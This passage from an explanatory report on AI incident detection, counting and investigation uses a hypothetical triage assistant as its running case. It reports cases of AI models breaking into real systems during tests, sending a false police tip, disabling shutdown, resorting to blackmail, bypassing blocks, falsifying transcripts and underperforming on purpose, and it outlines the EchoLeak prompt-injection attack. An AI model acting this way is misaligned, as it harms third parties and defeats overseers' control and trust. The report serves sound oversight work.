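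Evidence of a single failure may also be split between organisations, as it is with the triage assistant. Sidhu and colleagues point out that partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers may each hold some of the signals, so none of them can detect everything alone.

Confidentiality makes this worse in some industries. Financial firms report trading failures privately to their regulators, according to Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025) in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*. They searched the main AI incident databases in December 2024 and found that several algorithmic trading incidents were missing. Secrecy can't fully explain the gaps, because these incidents had already appeared in the news or on regulators' websites. The databases may have overlooked them, or their editors may not count ordinary trading algorithms as AI.

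### Layers of detection

Since every method of detection has large gaps, organisations need several. The table shows what each might do for the triage assistant.

| Layer | What it might catch | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated classifiers during use | A garbled or abusive answer | A polite, plausible "low urgency" |
| Later review of logs | A jump in low ratings for chest pain after March 11 | Anything the reviewers didn't search for |
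| Complaints from staff and patients | A bad rating that a nurse overrules | A bad rating that a nurse accepts |
| Outside researchers | Lower ratings for women with the same symptoms as men | A fault in one hospital's settings |
| News monitoring | The heart attack, if the family sued | Everything that never became public |

A classifier is a program, often a small AI model, that sorts text or actions into categories such as "allowed" and "suspicious". Developers typically run fast classifiers on every input and output, and slower, more thorough ones on whatever the fast ones flag. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors agents during tests. If an agent tries to break out of the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

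Because failures are rare, even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 50 sessions in ten million go wrong, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 45 real failures and about 10,000 harmless sessions, so fewer than one alert in 200 is real. If a second, slower check keeps 90% of the real failures and rejects 99% of the false alarms, about 40 real failures and 100 false alarms remain. A small team could read all 140 sessions, but the two checks would have missed about ten of the original 50 failures.

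Reviewing logs later allows more careful checks, but someone has to choose the right logs. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own models' hacking tests and stopped all such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The scan relied on an AI agent's search, which missed one set of transcripts. Anthropic came across that set in August while gathering material for METR and found a fourth case, from January.

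Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four serious cases and no others. This is fairly reassuring about break-ins but much less so about other kinds of misbehaviour, because a search for the most serious cases can miss milder ones.

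Two of the first three victim organisations had also failed to detect the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them, CyberScoop reported. It is unclear whether anyone was watching the network traffic during the tests. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress asked whether anyone had noticed unexpected outbound traffic before July 23 and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The office complained that Anthropic had not answered the first question when Congress asked it in August.

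Outsiders sometimes find problems that a company's own checks miss. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its testing of one of Anthropic's models. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use its models for unassigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The flaw had been open for several weeks.

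News monitoring covers many companies at once, but databases built from news stories contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse harms (Mengesha, Owen et al., *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026).

### How often people notice before monitors do

The best evidence on automated detection comes from Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for business customers. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, collected hundreds of thousands of resolved incidents from the company's internal records, covering June 2020 to February 2024. They compared these with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services. ("Incident" here means a service problem that engineers had to handle, whether or not it harmed anyone.)

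| Measure | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' alerts | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Distinct monitors per 100 incidents that monitors caught | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to contain the problem (arbitrary units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The monitors for AI services therefore missed more failures and raised more false alarms. Engineers had to pass 14.3% of human reports to a different team, compared with 9.3% of automated ones. Automated alerts usually named the failing service and often linked to instructions for fixing it.

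The gap is probably due in part to the immaturity of the services. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. The data also end in February 2024 and come from one company, which disclosed only normalised figures, so the percentages may be quite different today or at other companies.

The 38.3% is also a share of detected incidents only. Failures that neither a person nor a monitor noticed never entered Microsoft's records, so the study can't show what fraction of all failures the monitors missed.

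Chen and Yan's team read a smaller sample of severe incidents closely. About half were slowdowns or partial outages, and another 35.7% were failures to deploy a model or other resources. In only 14.5%, the service appeared to work but gave poor output or filtered the wrong content. The team notes that users often report this last kind. Monitors therefore probably do worse on plausible wrong answers than the overall figure suggests.

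### Three clocks in the Philadelphia case

An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and it went unnoticed for weeks, although Anthropic had the transcript all along. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model's instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the site gave no description. In a log, the submission would have looked much like a successfully completed task.

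The police learned of the tip on October 7, when Anthropic told them, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The tip's minimal impact was partly luck, since a more convincing message might have got past the spam filter and wasted a detective's time.

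The police heard about the tip 81 days after the model sent it. Hoefer argues that the case involved at least three intervals, which are useful to measure separately: occurrence to detection, detection to notification, and notification to correction. The intrusions during Anthropic's hacking tests are a good comparison.

| Clock | False police tip | First three hacking-test intrusions |
|---|---|---|
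| Occurrence to detection | About ten weeks (July 18 to late September) | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Detection to notification | One to two weeks | Within about a week |
| Notification to correction | Two days at most for cutting off web access; longer for changes to training | None for stopping the tests, which came before notification |

Better monitoring shortens the first clock, legal deadlines mostly affect the second, and the third depends on engineering and on who has the authority to stop a system.

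The third clock is the hardest to define. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic had cut off live web access in all its internal tests by October 9. This contained the problem but didn't fix it, and Anthropic said it was still changing how it trains its models. Correction can also come before notification, as it did with the hacking tests. A report should therefore give the four dates, with separate entries for containment and lasting repair, and let readers calculate the intervals.

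A company that published only its response times could look much better than it deserved. In the contractors' case, Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it had gone several weeks without knowing. Average detection times can also mislead, because they leave out incidents that nobody has found yet. In October 2026, any known incident from September had been found within weeks, while one from January might have taken nine months to find. Detection of recent incidents will therefore look faster than it is, unless the analyst compares only incidents found within the same period after they occurred, such as 90 days.

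### One incident or many

After detecting failures, people have to decide how to count them. If the shortened instructions caused the triage assistant to underrate twelve patients at three hospitals, they could count twelve incidents by patient, three by hospital or one by cause.

The AI Incident Database's editors proposed grouping repeats as variants. Paeth and colleagues define a variant as an incident that shares the causative factors of a known incident, involves the same AI systems and produces similar harms. Under this definition, the first patient's case would be an incident and the other eleven its variants. Grouping cases this way preserves each one while preventing a single widespread fault from dominating the database.

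The rule only works if someone knows the cause of each failure. Two crashes of the same car model might both look like failures of its automated driving, though in one the car braked for no reason and in the other it misread a sign. An editor could mark such cases as possible variants until investigators determine the causes.

It seems best to count people harmed, deployments affected and distinct causes separately. A hospital deciding whether to switch off the assistant needs to know how many people were harmed, and an engineer setting priorities needs to know how many distinct causes there are. Publishing any one of these counts as "the number of incidents" could confuse readers.

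Mengesha and colleagues show that the confusion can be large. They searched two public databases for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users.

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Harms described in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
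| Harms in the OECD entries, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 4 |

The problem became four, six, nearly ten or more than 5,000 times as large in a year, depending on the row. The biggest increase came almost entirely from two entries in the AI Incident Database that described broad patterns. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

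### Four problems with raw counts

Mengesha and colleagues designed their framework to avoid drawing conclusions from numbers like these. It addresses four problems.

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Analysts define and record incidents in inconsistent ways | Fix a precise question before counting |
| A count rises if systems become more harmful, but also if more people use them | Estimate harm and exposure separately |
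| Missing data look like an absence of harm | Grade the evidence, and decline to classify when it is too weak |
| Totals depend heavily on how many incidents people report | Compare two periods, so that a constant bias cancels out |

The precise question specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For the triage assistant, it might be, "Of the emergency patients the assistant rates each quarter, how many have a heart attack but get a low-urgency rating?"

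Exposure, meaning how much a system is used, often matters most when comparing incident counts. Suppose version A of an assistant has 50 incidents in 10 million sessions and version B has 20 incidents in 1 million. A has more incidents but a lower rate, at 5 per million sessions compared with 20 for B. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap. If incidents occur independently, the 95% interval is about 3.7 to 6.6 per million for A and 12 to 31 for B. If B had only two incidents in 100,000 sessions, its rate would still be 20 per million, but the interval would be about 2 to 72 and the comparison would be almost useless.

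Changing the unit of exposure can reverse a comparison of incident rates. Suppose A has 5 incidents per million sessions and B has 20. If A's sessions last five minutes on average and B's last an hour, A has 60 incidents per million hours and B still has 20. For a chatbot that answers single questions, sessions or answers may be a fair unit. For agents that work for hours, tool calls or hours are probably better. The report should state the unit and, where possible, give the rate in more than one unit.

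Uneven reporting can also distort a rate. In this example, A and B would be equally harmful only if people reported A's incidents a quarter as often as B's. That could happen if A is an old product whose users have stopped complaining, but an analyst can at least judge whether that explanation is plausible.

The framework then combines the trend in use with the trend in harm per use.

| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
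|---|---|---|
| Use rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Use falling | Concentrating | Receding |

For the chatbot question, Mengesha and colleagues estimated totals from usage figures instead of relying on the raw counts. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published test results on how well its models responded. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that other chatbots were similar. They estimated that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of about 4 million such conversations with US users in 2024, and in 4 million of about 12 million in 2025. Total harm therefore grew by about two-thirds while the share of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%, a pattern the framework classifies as "mitigating".

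"Mitigating" is an uncomfortable label for an increase of 1.6 million bad responses, and Mengesha and colleagues warn against reading it without the totals. They estimate only a 58.6% probability that the label is right, with 9.8% for "escalating" and the rest for no clear classification.

The evidence is too weak to justify such precise figures. The number of bad responses was estimated by multiplying the number of conversations by the failure rate in OpenAI's tests, so the fall from 60% to 33% is essentially OpenAI's measure of its own progress, applied to the whole industry. Those tests used deliberately challenging conversations, so the estimated totals are probably too high. Companion chatbots designed to agree with their users may not have improved at the same pace. The conclusion that use grew much faster than safety worsened, if safety worsened at all, is more reliable than any of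 the individual numbers.

Mengesha and colleagues could not use the framework to classify the trends for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't disclose their failed attempts. They recommend surveys and data from the companies, instead of incident reports, for very common or very private harms.

### The reporting odds ratio

Often nobody outside the company knows how many sessions each version handled, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. Drug regulators have the same problem, since they receive reports of side effects without knowing exactly how many people took each drug. One of their standard tools is the reporting odds ratio, which needs only the reports. It compares how common one kind of harm is among the reports on one product with how common it is among those on all the others.

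Suppose a database holds 200 reports on a new version of a chatbot, 40 of them about self-harm, and 2,000 reports on other versions, 100 of them about self-harm.

| | Self-harm reports | Other reports | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 40 | 160 | 40/160 = 0.25 |
| Other versions | 100 | 1,900 | 100/1,900 = 0.053 |

Dividing the first odds by the second gives 4.75, with a 95% interval of about 3.2 to 7.1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

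This means that self-harm makes up an unusually large share of the complaints about the new version, not that the version is 4.75 times as dangerous. A version that was twice as bad in every respect could generate twice as many reports of every kind without changing its ratio. Fixing many minor faults would reduce the number of other reports, so the ratio would rise even if the version caused no more self-harm than before.

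Publicity can create a false signal. Suppose the new version had only 10 self-harm reports alongside the 160 others, which gives an unremarkable ratio of about 1.2. A newspaper then covers a lawsuit over a suicide, and 30 more users report experiences they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The ratio rises to 4.75, though the software hasn't changed.

Publicity can also hide a real problem. If an earlier scandal had brought in 400 self-harm reports on the other versions instead of 100, the new version's 40 reports would give a ratio of about 1.2, which is too low to prompt an investigation.

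Under-reporting does less damage when it affects every kind of problem equally. If users of the new version report only half of each kind of problem, the figures become 20 and 80 and the ratio is still 4.75. But reporting is rarely that even, because people tend to report problems they can see and attribute to the product. The ratio would be close to useless for the hiring tool, because rejected applicants don't know that it ranked them.

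Analysts can therefore use the ratio to choose which reports to read first. An analyst who finds a value of 4.75 should remove duplicates, check how many of the 40 reports arrived before the news coverage, and ask the developer for the session counts needed to calculate a proper rate. If the reports from before the coverage still show an excess, the analyst should then find out what the new version does differently.

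## Investigating failures that cannot be read from the model

An analyst can use a high reporting odds ratio to decide which version of a chatbot to examine, but not to learn why that version fails. In ordinary software, an engineer can often trace a wrong result to a faulty line of code. But no programmer wrote a line that makes the triage assistant's model rate chest pain as low urgency. The model picked up that tendency in training, when an automatic procedure adjusted its weights to fit examples and feedback.

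Even the developer may not know which part of the training caused a failure. OpenAI, for example, gave only a tentative explanation of GPT-4o's flattery. Outputs also vary from run to run, so an engineer learns very little from resubmitting the nurse's note once and getting "urgent".

Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In one OpenAI test, an agent's chain of thought contained its plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites research showing that the written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the answer, and that penalising a model for writing about cheating can lead it to hide the cheating.

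For these reasons, looking for a single "root cause", as the EU's Code of Practice asks developers to do, is a doubtful goal. It is usually more realistic to look for contributing factors, which are conditions that made an incident more likely or worse without being its only cause.

### A framework for agent incidents

Ezell and colleagues borrow from the methods that aviation investigators use to trace a crash from an organisation's practices down to one person's mistake. They sort the possible causes of an agent's failure into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

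System factors are problems in how people built the agent, and they stay the same wherever it runs. They can arise from the training data and feedback, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), or the scaffolding, which is the code that passes text and commands between the model, its user and its tools. In May 2025, for example, a change to Grok's system prompt led the chatbot to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

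Contextual factors are specific to a particular use of the agent. The task may be ambiguous, a tool may be unavailable or more powerful than the task requires, or information may be missing, wrong or malicious. For example, a customer service agent that normally bases its advice on past orders might give generic advice when it can't access the order history.

Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the task. They come last in the causal chain, and the other factors help produce them. The framework divides them by function. The examples below concern an agent adding payments to a website.

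| Function | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent misses an input | It overlooks existing code and plans a duplicate |
| Understanding | It misjudges what an input means for the task | It doesn't recognise that subscriptions need repeat billing |
| Decision-making | It chooses a poor course of action | It builds its own card form instead of using a safer ready-made one |
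| Action execution | It carries out the plan badly | It leaves out the code for handling errors |

Ezell and colleagues use the framework's "cognitive" labels for observable flaws in behaviour and don't assume that agents think as people do.

They also set out what information an investigator needs to test for each kind of cause. Their list, condensed, looks like this:

| Information | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
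|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, scaffolding logs, system documents and change logs | Yes | No | No |
| User's prompts, outside information, details of the tools | No | Yes | No |
| Chain of thought, answers and actions, times and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact settings and access to the model, mainly for reconstructing the event | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The division is too neat in places. An investigator could hardly decide whether an agent had misunderstood a request without reading the request.

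Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that could read its user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem after researchers reported it.

The analysis starts with the system, where Copilot's scaffolding caught neither the malicious text coming in nor the confidential data going out. Microsoft hasn't published how these defences worked, so outsiders can't tell exactly where they fell short. The main contextual factor is that the attacker's text was in an inbox Copilot could access. It is unclear which other wordings would have had the same effect.

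The cognitive error may have been a failure of understanding, in which Copilot did not distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or a failure of decision-making, in which it distinguished them and obeyed the hidden commands anyway. The leak looks the same in both cases, but the remedies probably differ. Marking untrusted text more clearly might fix a failure of understanding, while fixing a failure of decision-making would require changing what the model does with commands it already recognises as untrusted.

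The last step is to list the evidence that would settle these questions. Logs of the email, the intermediate prompts and the output would show where the hidden text went. The chain of thought might show how the model interpreted it. Documents on the old defences and the repair would help investigators judge whether Microsoft had fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked one way of exploiting it. Without this evidence, the framework produces only a list of hypotheses, and it is not claimed to do more.

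In the chest pain case, the shortened instructions would be a system factor under the framework, and the failed record lookup and outdated guideline would be contextual factors. The framework has no obvious place for the nurse who accepted the rating, or for a hospital that may have had too few nurses that night. This omission is strange because the aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model has separate levels for supervision and organisational influences. An investigator would need to add them back.

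### Inferring causes from public reports

People who catalogue incidents from news stories have to work without logs. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) introduces Goals, Methods and Failures, the AI Incident Database's scheme for recording likely technical causes.

An annotator starts with the system's goal, such as translation, which is nearly always clear from the news coverage. The annotator then looks up the methods used in earlier incidents with the same goal and combines them with expert knowledge to infer the new system's method. The goal and method together suggest likely technical failures, such as concept drift or biased training data. The annotator marks each label "known" if it is nearly certain, or "potential" if it is more likely than not to be relevant, links it to a passage in the source, and can add a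 comment explaining the choice.

In the first 41 incidents, annotators assigned an average of 3.8 failure causes per incident and marked 49% of all labels as known. That percentage includes labels for goals, so the share of failure causes marked as known was probably lower.

The method is partly circular. If annotators wrongly blame biased data for several early chatbot incidents, those labels will make the same diagnosis look more plausible for the next one. Anyone counting causes across the database should therefore count the known ones separately. The categories are also broad. Ezell and colleagues mention a Korean chatbot that insulted minorities, an incident whose cause is listed in the database as "distributional bias". Readers can't tell from that label whether the bias came from, say, the instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training.

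### Replay and controlled comparison

An investigator with access to the system can rerun the case. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an article on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes what this requires. At a minimum, someone must have saved the full message history and a copy of the files the agent was working with. Even then, the agent may have used live websites that have since changed. Another language model could imitate the sites' responses, but the replay would then test a slightly different situation.

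A single replay proves little. If a failure has probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the probability that it never appears in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The probability that it appears at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a failure has probability p on each independent run, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) runs, which is roughly 3/p when p is small. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs on average needs about 2,995 runs, and one that occurs once in 10,000 needs about 29,956.

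Even common failures are easy to miss. The Alignment Forum article describes a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, had to make a small change to some software, but errors already in the code blocked the change. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the block, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. An investigator who replayed this task five times would have had a 50% chance of never seeing the behaviour, and would have needed 22 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

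By the same formula, a developer that runs 2,995 replays without a failure can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. But a chatbot that handles a million similar requests could still fail hundreds of times.

Replays are much more useful when the investigator changes one element at a time and compares the failure rates. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson ran such comparisons on another Chinese model, Kimi K2.5. They asked it to improve an email to potential investors in a fictional company. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs.

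When Aditya and Gerson replaced the legal review with a harmless document, the rate fell to zero, so something in the review was responsible. Removing only the ethically troubling content cut the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. It fell to about 3% only when they removed several elements together. Ethics wasn't the reason the model gave most often, so someone who relied on its explanations would have misjudged which factor mattered most.

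The recipient of the email also mattered. The model warned a company's board in 88% of runs, a regulator in 23% and landlords in 11%. This suggests that the recipient's financial interests affected the model's behavior, which few people would have guessed from the first result.

By the standard formula, about 40 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the one from 65% to 35% at the 5% significance level. Showing that a repair had halved a failure rate of one in 1,000 would take about 47,000 runs of each version. That is feasible if each run produces a short triage note, but not if an agent works for days on each run.

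Changing one element at a time can also mislead, because causes interact. In the funding email test, moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first. It lowered the rate of warnings only after Aditya and Gerson had removed several stronger influences. The chest pain case could have the opposite problem. Suppose the vendor replays the nurse's note 1,000 times in each of four configurations, with these invented results:

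| Instructions | Record lookup | "Low urgency" ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened | Failed, as on the night | 12% |
| Shortened | Working | 2% |
| Full | Failed | 2% |
| Full | Working | 1% |

Repairing either fault in the configuration that ran on the night of the incident removes most of the bad ratings, so each fault looks like the main cause. But introducing either one into the sound configuration adds only one percentage point, so neither looks important. Both descriptions are accurate because the failure came mostly from the combination of the two faults. An investigator who tested only one fault could blame or clear the wrong team.

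Replays can't establish what would have happened to this man without the two faults, because even the sound configuration rates him too low in 1% of runs. If the faults never prevented a low rating that would otherwise have occurred, the probability that they caused his low rating is (12 − 1)/12, or about 92%. A court might find that persuasive.

### Mistake or misalignment

With agents, investigators often want to know whether the system broke a rule by mistake or pursued something its user didn't want. The Alignment Forum article calls a harmful action a mistake if the AI system didn't recognise the harm, and misalignment if it recognised that the action went against the user's intent and proceeded anyway. A simple filter that blocks destructive commands may be enough to stop a confused agent, but an agent that deliberately evades its limits would probably get around it.

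The article lists ten alarming behaviours for which researchers later found less sinister explanations. In one test, models disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. The behaviour disappeared when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. In another test, Claude Opus 4.1 resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs when people were about to delete it. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed a line telling the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to pursue its goals.

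These examples justify caution about writing "deception" in an incident report. They don't show that alarming behaviour is usually harmless, because they were chosen to support the article's point. An 18% rate of blackmail is also worrying, however much the prompt contributed to it.

The investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking's shortcut shows what such methods can establish. The model took fewer shortcuts when the code contained fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding work. It never recommended leaving the errors alone when researchers asked what someone else ought to do, as it sometimes should have if it had wrongly believed that this was the right approach. To test whether it would hide its shortcuts, the researchers let it choose how thoroughly its work would be reviewed. It didn't choose the weaker review more often after taking a shortcut. The researchers concluded that the model did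 tend to avoid effort, but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They added that the last test could have failed to detect hiding because, for example, the model found it confusing or recognised it as a test.

The related paper *Model Incrimination* recommends generating hypotheses from the chain of thought and checking them with experiments. Nobody has an independent record of why a model acted, so the paper relies on several different experiments giving the same answer. Sometimes the experiments don't settle the question. In the discussion of *Why did my model do that?*, a critic strongly disputed that confusion fully explained why OpenAI's o3 had deliberately underperformed in tests. One of the investigators replied that the evidence against that explanation wasn't very compelling. An incident report on such a case should include both views.

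### Evidence from the model's internals and its training

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the calculations inside it. Their methods could, in principle, show whether Copilot had registered the hidden commands as foreign, even if its chain of thought didn't mention them. But most of this work has studied a single step of calculation or a single piece of reasoning, and an agent may take thousands of steps. Internal signals are also hard to interpret. The Alignment Forum article, drawing on the interpretability researcher Jack Lindsey, warns that one part of a model may drive an action while another part represents disapproval of it. Finding that disapproval wouldn't prove that the model as a whole "knew better" in the way a person might.

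Investigators can also look for the origin of a behaviour in the training data. This is easiest when a model reproduces a text nearly word for word, because a search can find the original. The New York Times, for example, found one of OpenAI's models reproducing its articles this way. A general habit is much harder to trace, since thousands of examples may each have contributed a little.

Anthropic's investigation of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, shows how tracing a habit back to training can help explain a failure. In one test, testers inserted fake defamatory claims about Anthropic into the model's web search results, and the model made up different results. This looked like deception to protect the company. Anthropic concluded that the model had taken the inserted text for a prompt injection and was applying what it had learned in training about ignoring such attacks.

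That is a more useful finding than "the model lied", because it identifies a particular part of the training that may have taught too broad a lesson. It is still an inference, and the most direct test would be to retrain the model without those examples and see whether the behaviour disappeared. Retraining a leading model would be very expensive, and the new model might differ in other ways too. Developers can run the test on smaller models, but a small model may not learn the same behaviour.

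### METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let outsiders study its agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the arrangement in unusual detail. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

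The investigators reviewed more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI provided a much broader one.

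METR then checked whether the broader set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that sent each one. It concluded that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, although most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Any investigator who depends on a company to select the evidence could use the same check.

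Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small and obvious, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. This is a serious problem for the whole approach, because transcripts are normally the best evidence of what an agent did.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself run about 5% of the agents involved. The model produced over a thousand pages of analysis, but it overlooked a large amount of data while preparing one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was assessing. METR found no sign that the model had lied but wasn't confident of being able to tell.

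An unreleased research model ran the other 95% or so of the agents. The investigators couldn't use it because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, closing it even to its own researchers. This was a reasonable precaution with a dangerous model, but it ruled out replays. For instance, METR judged that the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour, because an estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the permitted way. This explanation is plausible, but it remains unproven without a comparison in which the same model is given only solvable tasks.

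OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions about events between June 26 and July 13, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also couldn't explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment around the start of July 12. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training in teamwork had made agents follow one another's requests, but testing this was out of scope.

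Critics objected that the team was too small and the questions too narrow, and that a model involved in the breach should not have analysed the evidence. Some refused to call the investigation independent. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. It could also decide whether to invite METR back after a future incident.

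METR answered that OpenAI had been forthcoming and had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it. But METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced its judgement in drafting and editing. The critics are right that this falls well short of an air crash investigation. Still, the check on the transcripts gives good reason to trust the broad account of what the agents did, but the account of why they did it is much weaker.

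METR had already proposed fuller investigations in July, The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table compares the proposals with what happened in August.

| METR's proposal | August investigation |
|---|---|
| Independent researchers lead the investigation or review it in depth | Outsiders led it, but OpenAI could redact the report |
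| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| See complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Origins in training were out of scope |
| Remove parts of the training data and retrain, for the most thorough inquiries | Out of scope |

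METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. The August investigation fits that description. The encrypted model presumably still exists, so OpenAI could allow the missing replays later. (Whether the law should require such access is a question of accountability.)

### Staged reports

Causes can take months to establish, but the first report may be due within days. Sidhu and colleagues therefore propose initial, follow-up and final reports that share one identification number. The European Commission's template is similar, with open questions about the cause so that the definitive answer can wait for the final report. The OECD's form covers more from the start, including whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether people misused it or relied on it too much.

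The Commission's approach suits AI better, because a vendor that has to choose a cause in the first week will often choose wrongly and may then defend its choice. However, Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions without guidance can produce uninformative answers, so their form lists possible factors, such as data, user behaviour and organisational context. The form would be more useful if reporters could also mark each factor as known, estimated or unknown, as they already can for dates.

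The labels also need definitions. "Known" could mean that a record or a repeatable experiment supports the claim, and "estimated" could mean that the evidence favours it but other explanations remain. If we use the invented replay results above and suppose that a newer guideline made no difference, the reports on the chest pain case might then develop as follows.

| Question | Initial report, day 5 | Follow-up, week 6 | Final report, month 6 |
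|---|---|---|---|
| Did the record lookup fail? | Known: yes | Known: yes | Known: yes |
| Did the shortened instructions contribute? | Unknown | Estimated: yes, because the dates fit | Known: they raised the risk, mainly when the lookup failed |
| Did the outdated guideline contribute? | Unknown | Unknown | Estimated: no |
| Would the man otherwise have had a higher rating? | Unknown | Unknown | Estimated: yes, about 92% likely |
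| Why did the nurse accept the rating? | Unknown | Estimated: the ward was short of staff | Estimated: short staffing and trust in the assistant |
| Why does the model respond this way to the two faults? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A regulator should accept the last "unknown", since the vendor doesn't need the answer to restore the instructions or make the assistant warn staff about failed lookups. But for each "unknown", a final report should state the test that could resolve it and who could run that test. In this case, that is the model's developer, which has the weights and training data that the vendor lacks.

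## Dividing reporting duties among developers, deployers and the public

The model's developer can run tests that the vendor can't, but only if it hears about the chest pain case. The news has to pass through several organisations first, and any of them could fail to pass it on.

### What each party can see

| Party | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | His symptoms, the four-hour wait and the heart attack | That software rated him "low urgency" |
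| Hospital | The nurse's note, the rating, the staffing and the outcome | The vendor's instructions, the model version, and cases at other hospitals |
| Software vendor | Its instructions, the text sent to the model, and the ratings at every hospital it serves | What happened to the patients afterwards |
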